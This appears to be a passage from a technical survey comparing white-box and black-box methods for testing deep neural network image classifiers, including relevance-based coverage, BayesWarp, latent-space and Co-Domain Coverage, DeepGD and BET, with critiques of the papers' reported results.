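Researchers still combine gradients with neuron coverage. The baseline in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is a fuzzer that can alter inputs along gradients and keeps those that activate a new neuron or violate a specification.

### Relevance: how much a neuron contributed

A high activation doesn't mean that a neuron mattered to the answer, because the next layer may give it a small weight. Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the weights into account. It starts with the score of the class that the network chose and passes that score backward, layer by layer. Each neuron hands its share to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

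relevance of neuron j = sum over all neurons k in the next layer of (a_j × w_jk / total input to k) × relevance of k

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is the weight from j to k, and the total input to k is the sum of a_j w_jk over the neurons j that feed k. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

In the small network, the input (2.5, 1.5) gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and the output 3. The output weights are 1, -1 and 2, so the three neurons contribute 1, 0 and 2 to the output. These contributions are their relevances. The neurons h1 and h3 have the same activation, but h3 accounts for two thirds of the output and also causes the error.

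The relevance calculation only multiplies, adds and divides weights and activations. It runs backward through the network, as a gradient computation does, but uses no derivatives. In this case, it gives the same result as multiplying each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A tester who can read the weights and activations can therefore calculate relevance without software that computes gradients.

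### Coverage of important neurons

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, use relevance to decide which neurons to measure. They argue that criteria such as neuron coverage count neurons regardless of what they add to the decision. Their method, DeepImportance, has three steps:

1. Run the training data through the network and add up each neuron's relevance over all inputs. In one layer, usually the last hidden layer, keep the neurons with the highest totals.
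2. Group each of these neurons' training activations into clusters of similar values. A measure of how clearly the clusters separate decides how many there are.
3. Match each test input to the combination of clusters closest to its activations. Coverage is the share of all possible combinations that the tests reach.

Six neurons with three clusters each give 3^6, or 729, combinations. In the experiments, neurons had two to four clusters, so six neurons gave 64 to 486 combinations, and twelve gave 4,096 to 69,984. The score depends heavily on how many neurons the tester keeps. On LeNet-4, one test set scored 65.8% with six neurons and 18.1% with ten.

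The small network shows a weakness of this approach. With the training inputs (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 3), h3 is always zero and has no relevance, so DeepImportance would keep h1 and h2. Each has one cluster at 0 and another around 2.5, which makes four combinations. h1 and h2 are never active together, so only three combinations are possible and coverage cannot exceed 75%. The inputs (1, 0) and (2.5, 1.5) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so they fall in the same combination, although the network is right on one and wrong on the other. A neuron with no relevance on the training data cannot be selected, even if it causes failures elsewhere. Relevance may be a better guide to faults inside the training range than outside it.

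Gerasimou and colleagues tested whether their criterion responds to meaningful changes. They added noise either to the 2% of pixels with the most relevance or to the same number of random pixels. Noise on the relevant pixels gave a higher coverage score in every case, but the difference was often small. On LeNet-4 with six neurons, the scores were 65.8% for relevant pixels and 64.2% for random ones. They had used relevance propagation to choose both the pixels and the neurons, so some agreement between them was likely from the start.

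### Coverage of decision paths

Neuron path coverage extends the idea to the whole network. For each input, *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) ranks the neurons in each layer by relevance and selects them from the top until their combined relevance exceeds a set fraction of the output score. The selected neurons in all the layers form the input's critical decision path. With the fraction at 0.7, the path for (1, 0) in the small network consists of h1 alone. The path for (2.5, 1.5) contains both h3 and h1, because the combined relevance must exceed 2.1 and h3 has only 2.

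The method then extracts a path for every training input, groups similar paths within each class, and merges each group into one typical path. To score a new input, it computes the overlap between the input's path and each typical path of the predicted class, layer by layer. The overlap is the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in either. In the small network, the typical path for the positive class is h1, so the overlap is 1 for (1, 0) and 1/2 for (2.5, 1.5). Unlike DeepImportance, the criterion separates the correct answer from the wrong one in this example.

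Coverage is the share of overlap ranges that the tests reach. Xie and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 200 ranges for every layer of every typical path. A model with 10 classes, four typical paths per class and 12 layers would have 96,000 ranges. One input reaches at most 48 of them, so full coverage would take at least 2,000 inputs. A second version of the criterion replaces the overlap with a distance between the test input's activations along the path and those of the training input with the most similar path.

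To check that the paths matter, Xie and colleagues set the activations of the neurons on each path to zero. On VGG16, an image classifier that they had trained on small photographs, the paths contained an average of 13.3% of the neurons in each layer. Zeroing these neurons changed every prediction, while zeroing all the others changed only 1.5% of predictions. The difference was smaller for a VGG16 trained on ten ImageNet classes, where the paths contained 51.9% of the neurons and zeroing the rest still changed 13.9% of predictions. The test is good evidence that relevance identifies the neurons behind a decision, but it doesn't show whether a test set that covers more paths finds more faults.

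The formulas that Xie and colleagues give need only weights, activations and training data, though an implementation may well use the back-propagated gradients that Yuan and colleagues mention. Contribution coverage, as Guo and colleagues describe it, doesn't need gradients either. It multiplies each neuron's output by the weight of its connection to the next layer and counts the products above a threshold.

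### Gradient vector coverage

According to Guo and colleagues, gradient vector coverage uses the gradients of the weights between the last hidden layer and the logits, the raw class scores. Each input produces a list of these gradients, and the input counts as new if its list is further than a set distance from every earlier input's list. The score has no upper limit, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage.

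These gradients are much easier to obtain than gradients with respect to the input, because only one layer lies between the weights and the output. In the small network, the rate at which y changes with the weight on h3 is the activation of h3. At (2.5, 1.5), the gradients for all three weights are (1, 0, 1), the same as the activations. If a tester differentiates the usual training error for classifiers (cross-entropy) instead of a raw score, each gradient is an activation multiplied by the difference between a class's probability and its target value of 0 or 1. A tester with the last layer's activations and the class probabilities could then compute the criterion by hand, without full access to the network.

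### BayesWarp: a saliency map and a search by confidence

*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents BayesWarp, a tool that uses gradients only to compute a saliency map of the starting image. BayesWarp restricts all changes to the regions that mattered most to the model's decision, then searches within those regions using only the model's output probabilities.

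The tool can build the map in three ways:

- Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a class score with respect to the outputs of a convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for local patterns) and produces a coarse heat map.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image, such as a black one, to the actual image.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

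BayesWarp keeps the top 10% of pixels, draws boxes around connected groups of them, and merges boxes that overlap or lie close together. The final region can cover at most 60% of the image.

The search then tries to turn the original prediction into another class, beginning with the most probable alternative. Let t be the model's probability for the target class and o its probability for the original class. Duan and colleagues define the score to maximize as

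score = w × t - (1 - w) × o, where w = t / (t + o)

The search maximizes t - o, the difference between the probabilities of the target class and the original class. The paper describes w as an adaptive weight that shifts the emphasis from weakening the original class to strengthening the target class, but w cancels out, because substituting it gives (t² - o²) / (t + o), which equals t - o.

BayesWarp keeps the search manageable by laying a coarse grid over the region instead of changing pixels one by one. It changes the brightness of each cell and blends the changes smoothly across the pixels. The grid has 4 by 4 cells for ImageNet photographs, 2 by 2 for small photographs, and a single cell for digits. At each step, the tool draws 32 random changes to the grid. A Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the earlier queries, predicts the score for each change and the uncertainty of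 that prediction. BayesWarp applies the change with the highest sum of predicted score and uncertainty, queries the network, and updates the Gaussian process with the result. Adding the uncertainty makes the search try directions where earlier queries provide little information.

Duan and colleagues tested six models: LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 on digits, VGG16 and ResNet18 on small photographs, and VGG19 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. They used 100 correctly classified training images per dataset as seeds and allowed every tool 10,000 mutations per seed. They counted any change in prediction as a failure. The table shows the number of failures found, to the nearest ten, by the SmoothGrad version of BayesWarp and by the best of the earlier tools they ran on each model.

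| Model | Best earlier tool | BayesWarp | BayesWarp without the saliency step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 1,820 (ADAPT) | 3,190 | 1,930 |
| LeNet-5 | 1,650 (SUNTest) | 3,830 | 2,090 |
| VGG16 | 4,120 (NSGen) | 4,750 | 2,580 |
| ResNet18 | 4,090 (NSGen) | 5,260 | 3,110 |
| VGG19 | 4,630 (NSGen) | 5,750 | 2,690 |
| ResNet50 | 4,390 (NSGen) | 5,600 | 2,910 |

Integrated Gradients did even better on ImageNet, with 6,150 failures on VGG19 and 6,240 on ResNet50. BayesWarp found at least one failure for every seed on the four larger models and for just under half the seeds on the two LeNets.

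The paper defines these counts as totals over all seeds, but they look more like averages per seed. If 4,750 were the total for VGG16, then at the reported 0.31 seconds per failure, the tool would have had to make a million mutations, each with an update of the statistical model, in about 25 minutes. The counts are also a poor measure of the number of faults. After the prediction changes, BayesWarp keeps searching toward the same class and records every further wrong answer, so many failures may be slight variations of one another.

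The coverage results go against the idea that a good test set activates as many neurons as possible. The BayesWarp paper's introduction lists higher neuron coverage among its results, but BayesWarp had lower neuron coverage than every earlier tool on every model where they were compared. On VGG19, the SmoothGrad version reached 41.9%, compared with 52.6% for ADAPT and 55.4% for NSGen. It did better on top-k coverage, with 42.7% compared with 25.8% for ADAPT and 28.5% for NSGen. Its critical neuron coverage, which counts only neurons with a large influence on the decision, was also higher, at 34.5% compared with 14.1% and 16.5%. But that criterion uses gradients to find the influential neurons, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor their method.

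Without the saliency step, BayesWarp could change the whole image, and it found 40% to 53% fewer failures. It then found fewer than NSGen on all four larger models, so its lead there seems to depend on the saliency map. The figures for ResNet18 and ResNet50 need caution, however. Their failure counts without the map are exactly 0.59 and 0.52 times the counts with it, and the reported shares of seeds with at least one failure are also 0.59 and 0.52, a match that would be rare between two separate measurements.

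Removing the map also enlarges the area that the tool changes. The same coarse grid then covers the whole image, so on digits the tool can only brighten or darken the entire picture. Duan and colleagues did not test a version that confined the changes to a random region of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing which pixels mattered and how much from changing a smaller area. This matters to a tester without gradients, who could easily restrict the search to a box in the middle of the image. Such a tester could also build a saliency map with a gradient-free method.

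A second ablation kept the map and replaced the Bayesian search with random changes. The reported failure counts are 5% of the full method's on all six models, to within rounding. Measured averages would be very unlikely to show the same ratio on every model, so these figures cannot support any conclusion about the value of the search.

### Which methods run on which release

The table below covers these methods and the activation-based ones from the previous section, assuming that the developer has not disguised the compiled file. For a compiled file, "Runs" means that the tester can get the activations with the debugging option or by editing the file. "Rewrite" means that the tester first has to re-implement part of the method or the model. For DeepXplore, ADAPT and BayesWarp, this means rebuilding the network in a framework that computes gradients. For DeepImportance and neuron path coverage,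 the tester only has to program the relevance rule, using the weights from the file.

A tester can still run BayesWarp's search, but not its gradient-based saliency step, on a service that returns only probabilities. At 10,000 mutations per seed, 100 seeds would take about a million queries. TensorFuzz can also run on such a service if the tester tracks the probabilities instead of activations.

| Method | Open weights | Compiled file on a device | Service returning probabilities | Service returning a label or text |
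|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, top-k and NeuraL coverage | runs | runs | cannot run | cannot run |
| k-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage | runs with training data | runs with training data | cannot run | cannot run |
| TensorFuzz | runs | runs | rewrite | cannot run |
| DeepSensor | runs | rewrite | cannot run | cannot run |
| DeepXplore | runs with a second open model | rewrite, with a second open model | cannot run | cannot run |
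| ADAPT | runs | rewrite | cannot run | cannot run |
| DeepImportance and neuron path coverage | runs with training data | rewrite, with training data | cannot run | cannot run |
| Gradient vector coverage | runs | rewrite | cannot run | cannot run |
| BayesWarp | runs | rewrite | search only | cannot run |

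## The case for judging a test set by its inputs and outputs

None of the methods in the previous two sections can run on a service that returns only a label or text. A tester can still examine the inputs and the answers. Advocates of this approach consider it useful even to testers who have more access.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, argue for the strictest version, in which the tester scores the inputs without running the model. They point out that running a large model on a big pool of unlabeled inputs can be impractical, and they don't trust an inaccurate model's outputs to show which inputs matter. They rely instead on an idea from ordinary software testing, that failure-causing inputs often lie close together. A test that resembles an earlier one therefore adds little, and a varied test set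 should find more faults.

### Geometric diversity

Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to compare their content, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues first run every image through VGG-16, an openly available image classifier, and record the activations of a late layer as the image's features. Because these features come from VGG-16, the tester needs nothing from the model under test.

Let V be a table with one row per input and one column per feature. The score is

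geometric diversity = determinant of (V × V transposed)

The rows of V are vectors in feature space, and the determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box that they span. Similar inputs have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, which makes the box almost flat.

Suppose two inputs are represented by vectors of length 1, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying V by its transpose gives a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and c in the other two places. The score is the determinant of this matrix, 1 - c². If the inputs have nothing in common, c is 0 and the score is 1. If c is 0.9, the score is 0.19, and if the inputs are identical, the score is 0.

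Aghababaeyan and colleagues scale each feature to run from 0 to 1, so the arrows have different lengths, and longer arrows also raise the score. They take the logarithm of the determinant because the determinant of a large table can be too big for a computer to store.

A single duplicate reduces the set's score to zero, however varied the other inputs are, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The set must also be smaller than the number of features, because the determinant is always zero once the inputs outnumber the features. A tester with a large set can take the features from a layer of VGG-16 that has more of them.

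The score has no maximum that would count as full coverage. Adding a third arrow of length 1 at right angles to the first two leaves a score of 0.19 unchanged, although the set now contains something new. Geometric diversity can therefore rank test sets of the same size, but a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared sets of the same size when they found that geometric diversity correlated with faults better than neuron-based criteria did.

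They also tried normalized compression distance, a measure based on file compression. If two inputs each compress to 1,000 bytes and the pair compresses to 1,100, the second adds little and the distance is (1,100 - 1,000)/1,000, or 0.1. If the pair compresses to 1,900 bytes, the distance is 0.9. The measure works on any kind of data, including text.

### Coverage of a latent space

To report coverage as a percentage, a tester needs a list of everything a test set could cover. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) proposes getting this list from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an input into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. The numbers describe features of the input, such as the tilt of a handwritten digit, though many have no obvious meaning. Their possible values form the *latent space*, in which nearby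 points decode to similar inputs.

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a criterion called manifold combination coverage. They cut each factor into k sections that hold equal numbers of training inputs. With d factors,

manifold combination coverage = (combinations of sections that contain a test) / k^d

The small network from the first section shows how this can reveal a fault. Let the two factors be x1 and x2, each cut at 1.5 into a low and a high section, giving four combinations. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are low on both factors, so coverage is 1/4. A tester who tries the combination with both factors high might pick (2.5, 1.5), where the network returns 3 instead of 1. Every input in that combination except (1.5, 1.5) exposes the fault, so the tester can find it without looking at any neurons. The example is favorable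 because the cuts happen to isolate a region where the network fails.

In a demonstration on handwritten digits, Byun and colleagues divided each of two factors into ten sections, giving 100 combinations, and deliberately left every 2 and 6 out of the test set. The remaining 45 images covered 34 of the combinations. Decoding points from the empty combinations produced pictures of the missing digits and a 0 in a style the test set lacked. Neuron coverage has no equivalent, since a tester can't tell from an inactive neuron's index what kind of image to collect.

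They then compared the criterion with white-box ones on nine models, three each for digits, small photographs and steering a car. Each criterion picked up to 10,000 tests from a pool of 55,000 to 90,000. The results varied widely by task:

- On digits, 7% to 8% of the tests picked by manifold coverage revealed failures, compared with 11% to 12% of random picks.
- On photographs, the two were level for two models. The random figure for the third looks like a misprint.
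- On steering, manifold coverage reached 31% to 65%, compared with 16% to 17% for random picks.

The steering images came from different circumstances than the training images, which Byun and colleagues suggest favored criteria that reward novelty. Manifold coverage also produced a more representative mix of steering angles. On a scale where 1 means the same mix as in the training data, its test sets scored 0.76 to 0.81, while random ones scored 0.64.

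Picking the inputs the model was least certain about worked better than any coverage criterion. It raised the share of failures to 25–43% on digits and photographs and to 56–78% on steering. Adding a coverage criterion lowered these figures. For the classifiers, this method needs only the output probabilities. For steering, Byun and colleagues measured uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with random neurons switched off, which an outside tester usually cannot do.

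### How the combinations grow

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Byun and colleagues limited this number by using seven factors in their main experiment. Dividing each factor into five sections gives 78,125 combinations, so 10,000 tests could cover at most 12.8% of them. With six sections, the limit falls to 3.6%.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, avoid this by counting combinations of only a few factors at a time, usually three. One test then covers many combinations. The table shows the effect before any correction for impossible combinations.

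| Factors | Sections per factor | Combinations of all factors | Combinations of three factors | Fewest tests that could cover every three-factor combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 640 | 64 |
| 7 | 5 | 78,125 | 4,375 | 125 |
| 10 | 5 | 9,765,625 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 63 | 20 | about 9 × 10^81 | 317,688,000 | 8,000 |

The last row matches one of their autoencoders for small color photographs. No test set could cover 10^81 combinations. A minimum of 8,000 tests is manageable, though the true minimum may be higher. In exchange, the tester gives up any guarantee about faults that appear only when four or more factors take particular values together.

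### Filtering out unrealistic inputs

An encoder assigns a position in the latent space to anything, even random noise, so unrealistic inputs can inflate a coverage score. Input Distribution Coverage tries to prevent this:

1. A detector rejects inputs that look unlike the training data.
2. The encoder describes the remaining inputs. The method ignores factors that barely change from one input to another.
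3. The method discards inputs that lie unusually close to the center of the latent space or unusually far from it.
4. It cuts each factor into sections and divides the number of combinations that the tests reach by the number that realistic inputs could reach.

Dola and colleagues give an example with four images of simple shapes. The detector rejects one that is completely black. Five of the autoencoder's ten factors are noise, and the other five have four sections each, for a total of 20. Counting each factor separately, the three remaining images cover 11 of the 20 sections, or 55%. Two more images, decoded from suitable points in the latent space, raise coverage to 100%. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) later built a test generator based on this idea.

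The shapes also allowed a controlled check, because the dataset's creators had set each shape's size and position. Images in two of the six sizes gave 60.6% coverage. Adding about 12,000 images in a third size raised coverage to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images in the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. This is good evidence that the score depends more on variety than on quantity, at least for artificial images that vary in a few well-defined ways.

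The evidence that coverage tracks faults is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of failures, but they built each test set by adding inputs to the previous one. Coverage and the failure count could therefore only rise or stay level, so almost any coverage score would have produced a similar correlation.

The filter is the most questionable part of the method. *TEASMA* (2023), another team's study of how to judge whether a test set is adequate, notes that white-box criteria measure coverage for unfamiliar inputs too, while Input Distribution Coverage counts only familiar ones. This is a drawback if the model will receive unfamiliar inputs in use. The small network's training inputs all had one value at zero, so a filter fitted to them would probably reject (2.5, 1.5), the input that reveals the fault.

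Filters also differ in how many images they accept as realistic. Dola and colleagues compared three detectors on 2,000 altered photographs, and the detectors accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845 of them. Their preferred detector took between two and just over three hours to process 10,000 small images, while the other steps took about a minute or less. A faster detector cut the total time for one dataset from 11,047 seconds to 893, but it relies on a classifier's output scores.

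### Measures that use the answers

Once the tester can send queries, the answers provide another way to judge a test set. Mani and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, propose four measures:

- how evenly the tests are spread over the classes
- how many lie near the center of their class
- how many lie near a boundary between classes
- whether every pair of classes has tests near its shared boundary

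A test set of 1,000 digits might contain 100 of each digit and still have no 4 that resembles a 9, and only the last measure would detect that gap. To compute the distances, the tester needs access to the tested model's activations if the features come from its own layers, but needs nothing from the model if they come from a separate network. If a service returns probabilities, the difference between the two highest is a rough substitute for the distance to a boundary.

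A tester can also count label combinations when a model attaches several labels to one input, as a photo tagger does. Twenty labels form 190 pairs, and the pair "dog" and "snow" remains uncovered if the model has output each label during testing but never both for the same input. This works even on a service that returns no probabilities. However, some pairs may never occur in reality, and a pair can count as covered because the model gave a wrong label.

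### Co-Domain Coverage

Gupta, Saha and Rai (2024), in *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage*, use both the predicted label and its probability. They arrange the co-domain, the set of all outputs a model could give, as a grid with one row for each of N classes and M columns for equal bins of probability. Each input goes into the cell for its predicted class and the probability of that class. With ten bins, a photograph of a ship that the model calls a truck with probability 0.689 goes into the truck row, in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7.

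Co-Domain Coverage = (cells with at least one input) / (N × M)

A second version counts up to k inputs per cell and divides the total by N × M × k. Suppose M is 10 and a model with ten classes gives "truck" at 0.689, "truck" at 0.64 and "ship" at 0.97 for three inputs. The inputs occupy two of 100 cells, so coverage is 2% under the first version. With k set to 2, the second version gives 3/200, or 1.5%.

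Some cells must stay empty. With ten classes, the highest probability cannot be below 0.1, so coverage stops at 90%.

Gupta and colleagues chose this grid after examining a classifier of small photographs that was right 94.2% of the time. Its correct answers mostly had high probabilities and were spread evenly over the classes, while its wrong answers had widely varying probabilities and were more common in some classes than others. Trying to fill the whole grid therefore pushes a search toward the kinds of output that are common among errors. With ten classes and 100 bins, 800 of the 900 reachable cells lie below a probability of 0.9.

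The fuzzer, CoDoFuzz, starts with correctly classified images. It picks one and applies a change that should not affect the right answer, such as a crop, a rotation, a blur or a shift in contrast. The original label can therefore serve as the oracle. If the new image stays close enough to the original and lands in a cell that still has room, CoDoFuzz adds it to the test set and to the pool of images for further changes. Otherwise it discards the image. The search stops after 10,000 rounds or six hours.

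Gupta and colleagues ran the same fuzzing procedure with ten activation-based criteria. They repeated each run five times with different starting images. The table compares Co-Domain Coverage (CDC) with the best of the ten in each column. An error type is a pair consisting of the true class and the wrong class the model chose.

| Dataset | Wrong answers, CDC | Wrong answers, best other | Error types, CDC | Error types, best other |
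|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,487 | 842 | 57 | 50 |
| Clothing | 2,384 | 2,227 | 55 | 51 |
| House numbers | 2,425 | 1,992 | 72 | 66 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 2,496 | 1,756 | 83 | 84 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,704 | 2,762 | 1,059 | 891 |
| ImageNet | 5,206 | 3,143 | 1,660 | 1,119 |

According to the paper's text, CDC revealed the most error types on every dataset. But the paper's figures show that TensorFuzz's distance-based criterion revealed the most on the ten-class photographs, one more than CDC.

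These results show that a search guided by two output values can compete with one that reads every layer. They don't show that CDC selects better tests, because Gupta and colleagues give the number of wrong answers but not the size of each test set. Neuron coverage was bound to collect few errors, since it fills up quickly and then rejects nearly everything, and it found one error on digits.

The model's average uncertainty about the test images is a fairer comparison, since it doesn't grow with the number of images. CDC's images had the highest average on all six datasets. But its grid favors uncertain answers by design, and Gupta and colleagues did not compare it with a simple search for low-confidence images.

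CDC did little better than its rivals at improving the models. Retraining the digit classifier on CDC's images raised its accuracy on randomly altered digits from 92.2% to 98.5%, compared with 98.3% for TensorFuzz's criterion. On the ten-class photographs, TensorFuzz's criterion did slightly better.

CDC can also miss confident errors. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence falls in the same cell as a right answer at 0.99, and once that cell is full, the fuzzer ignores both.

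### What these measures need

| Measure | Queries to the tested model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | none | a separate open network |
| Manifold combination coverage | none | an autoencoder, and training data or something close to it |
| Input Distribution Coverage | none | the same, plus a filter for unrealistic inputs |
| Label combinations | one per input, for the labels | none |
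| Co-Domain Coverage | one per input, for the top label and its probability | none |

The two latent-space criteria need no access to the model's internals, but they do need its training data. If a tester has to train the autoencoder on substitute data, the criteria measure coverage of that data instead. A tester who has to guess each neuron's training range faces a similar problem.

When a service returns only a label, the Co-Domain Coverage grid has only one column, and the score is the share of classes that have appeared. This is usually too easy to satisfy, since a few dozen varied inputs may be enough to cover ten classes.

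### Objections and replies

An input measure depends on which inputs the helper network treats as similar. VGG-16 was trained to tell objects apart, so it may treat two photographs as near duplicates even if they differ in a detail that matters for the tested model. The choice of autoencoder also affects the score. The four autoencoders that Dola and colleagues trained kept 4, 4, 8 and 15 useful factors for the same clothing images, and gave identical test sets different coverage scores. The helper network can also be much larger than the tested model. Byun and colleagues used autoencoders with 13 to 38 million parameters to test models with at most a million.

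Activations have a similar problem. If a steering network never learned to detect the edge of the road, two images that differ only there may produce nearly the same activations, and a criterion based on them would count the second image as redundant. A separate helper network might distinguish the two, which is a reason to use one but not to trust a single score from it. Testers should compare scores only if they come from the same helper, and check important conclusions with another.

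A more serious objection is that an input measure gives a test set the same score whatever model is tested, so it cannot show where a particular model is weak. Removing the faulty term 2*h3 from the small network would make it correct on every input, but the coverage of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still be 1/4.

Byun and colleagues consider this independence an advantage. Developers may retrain a model hundreds of times, and every change to its structure can alter a white-box score. In their example, two networks perform equally well, but one uses sigmoid functions, whose outputs are always positive, and the other uses hyperbolic tangents, whose outputs can be negative. With a threshold of zero, a single input gives the first network nearly 100% neuron coverage and the second much less, though the test is equally thorough for both. An input measure avoids this problem, and a team can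 use it while still collecting data, before any model exists. Testers of ordinary software likewise check coverage of the requirements as well as the code, because code coverage cannot reveal a missing function.

The reply is convincing for a team that will reuse one test set on many versions of a model. It helps less if a tester has one released model and can label only a few hundred inputs. The results of Byun and colleagues show that the model's own uncertainty is valuable information in that case.

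Most of the evidence also comes from image classifiers. The steering models are not classifiers, but they too take images as input, and Dola and colleagues list text and regression (predicting a number) as untested. The definitions of geometric diversity and latent-space coverage don't require images, provided that a suitable helper network exists for the data. Co-Domain Coverage is harder to transfer because its grid needs a fixed list of classes, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

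## The case for finding failures by queries alone

Coverage is only a means of finding failures, so advocates of testing by queries alone skip the score and look for failures directly in the model's outputs. They can cite Byun and colleagues, whose uncertainty-based selection beat every coverage criterion. Developers can also use the failures to improve the model. In *BET*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2022) added 500 failure-causing images to the training data of four image classifiers and trained them for five more rounds. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, while the same extra training without those images changed it by less than one point.

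A tester can look for failures among existing inputs or generate new ones.

### Selecting the least certain inputs

Suppose a tester has 10,000 unlabeled images but can only afford to label 100. The method in *DeepGini* (2019) is to run all the images through the classifier and label those with the highest Gini score:

Gini score = 1 - (sum of the squared class probabilities)

Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) give a score of 1 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.5, and (0.9, 0.1) gives 1 - 0.81 - 0.01 = 0.18. A completely certain classifier scores 0. With ten classes, the score cannot exceed 0.9.

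Maximum-probability selection, or MaxP, uses a simpler score, 1 minus the highest probability. If the probabilities are accurate, so that answers given with probability 0.7 are right 70% of the time, this score is the chance of an error. MaxP and Gini rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but can differ when there are three. For example, MaxP ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0) above (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, while Gini ranks it below, with scores of 0.50 and 0.56.

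Both methods miss confident errors. Suppose the small network classifies inputs by the sign of y, and the standard logistic function turns y into a probability. At (0.1, 0), y is 0.1, so the answer is right but the Gini score is almost 0.5. At (10, 11), y is 35 although the correct value is -1, so the answer is wrong but the Gini score is almost zero. A tester who labels the highest-scoring inputs first would therefore label the correct answer before the wrong one.

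### DeepGD: uncertainty and diversity together

The 100 least certain images might all be 4s that look like 9s, and all expose the same fault. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, therefore search for a set of images with both a high average Gini score and high geometric diversity, the volume-based measure of variety from the previous section. They use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate sets by recombining them:

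1. Start with 700 random sets of the required size.
2. Take two sets, sort each by Gini score, cut both at the same random point and join the two upper parts. The two lower parts form another set.
3. In many of the new sets, find the 2% of images with the lowest Gini scores. Replace the half of these that adds least to diversity with random images.
4. Keep the best sets and repeat for 300 generations.
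5. Among the sets that no other set beats on both measures, choose the one closest to the best value reached on each.

The tester needs only one query for each image in the pool, because the search can reuse the stored probabilities.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested six combinations of model and dataset with budgets of 100, 300 and 500 labels. They estimated the number of faults by clustering all the misclassified images in each test set, which gave 85 to 187 faults per model. The table shows the number of faults found with 100 labels as a percentage of the most that 100 labels could reveal.

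| Dataset and model | Random | Best white-box method | Gini | MaxP | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-1 | 12 | 31 | 28 | 41 | 42 |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 13 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| Clothing, LeNet-4 | 10 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 11 | 19 | 43 | 43 | 47 |
| Small photographs, 12-layer network | 14 | 35 | 54 | 55 | 59 |
| Small photographs, ResNet20 | 11 | 42 | 56 | 52 | 57 |

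The paper's "white-box" methods read activations. The best of them was always a version of surprise adequacy, and neuron coverage found 4% to 25% of the faults. DeepGD beat the best white-box method by 15 percentage points on average and the worst by 41. With 500 labels, it found 67% to 78% of the faults.

DeepGD's lead over other black-box methods was much smaller. With 100 labels, it beat the second-best method by 2 points on average and by at most 4. Averaged over all three labeling budgets, it beat MaxP by about 2.4 points. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend DeepGD partly because the second-best method changed from model to model. Gini, for example, did badly on LeNet-1. DeepGD took 200 to 850 seconds, compared with about five for Gini or MaxP, but the difference matters little if people then have to label the images.

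Even DeepGD's small lead may be partly an artifact, because DeepGD measures diversity with features from the VGG-16 network and the fault count comes from clusters based on the same features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues reply that the misclassified images form very different clusters from the test set as a whole. That makes a circular result less likely but doesn't rule it out. The much larger gap between black-box and white-box selection doesn't depend on this overlap, because Gini and MaxP also beat the white-box methods in nearly every case without using VGG-16.

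The models made unusually many errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately undertrained some of them to leave room for improvement, and the two digit classifiers had accuracies of only 84.5% and 87.9%. Digit classifiers of this kind often reach 99%, and selection may work differently when a model misclassifies only one image in a hundred.

### BET: changing patches of pixels

Selection can only find failures that are already in the pool. BET, the tool by Wang and colleagues, creates new ones for convolutional networks. These networks slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, and neighboring weights often have the same sign. If four neighboring weights are 2, 3, 1 and 2, adding 1 to all four pixels raises the output by 8. Alternately adding and subtracting 1 changes it by only 2. BET cannot see the weights, so it tries changes in simple shapes and keeps those that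 work:

1. Choose a wrong class as the target.
2. Divide the image into equal squares or lines and change the pixel values in one of them by a fixed amount.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if the probability of the target class rises.
4. After trying every piece, divide the image into smaller pieces and continue.
5. When the target's share of the query budget runs out, move on to another wrong class.

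Wang and colleagues tested 5,000 images from each of three datasets, with 30,000 queries per image and no pixel value changed by more than 13 on a 0 to 255 scale. On VGG19, BET found an average of 7,060 failure-causing versions of each ImageNet photograph, while ADAPT, the best gradient-based tool in the comparison, found 3,155. BET also found more failures than ADAPT on the other five models, though the lead was sometimes small.

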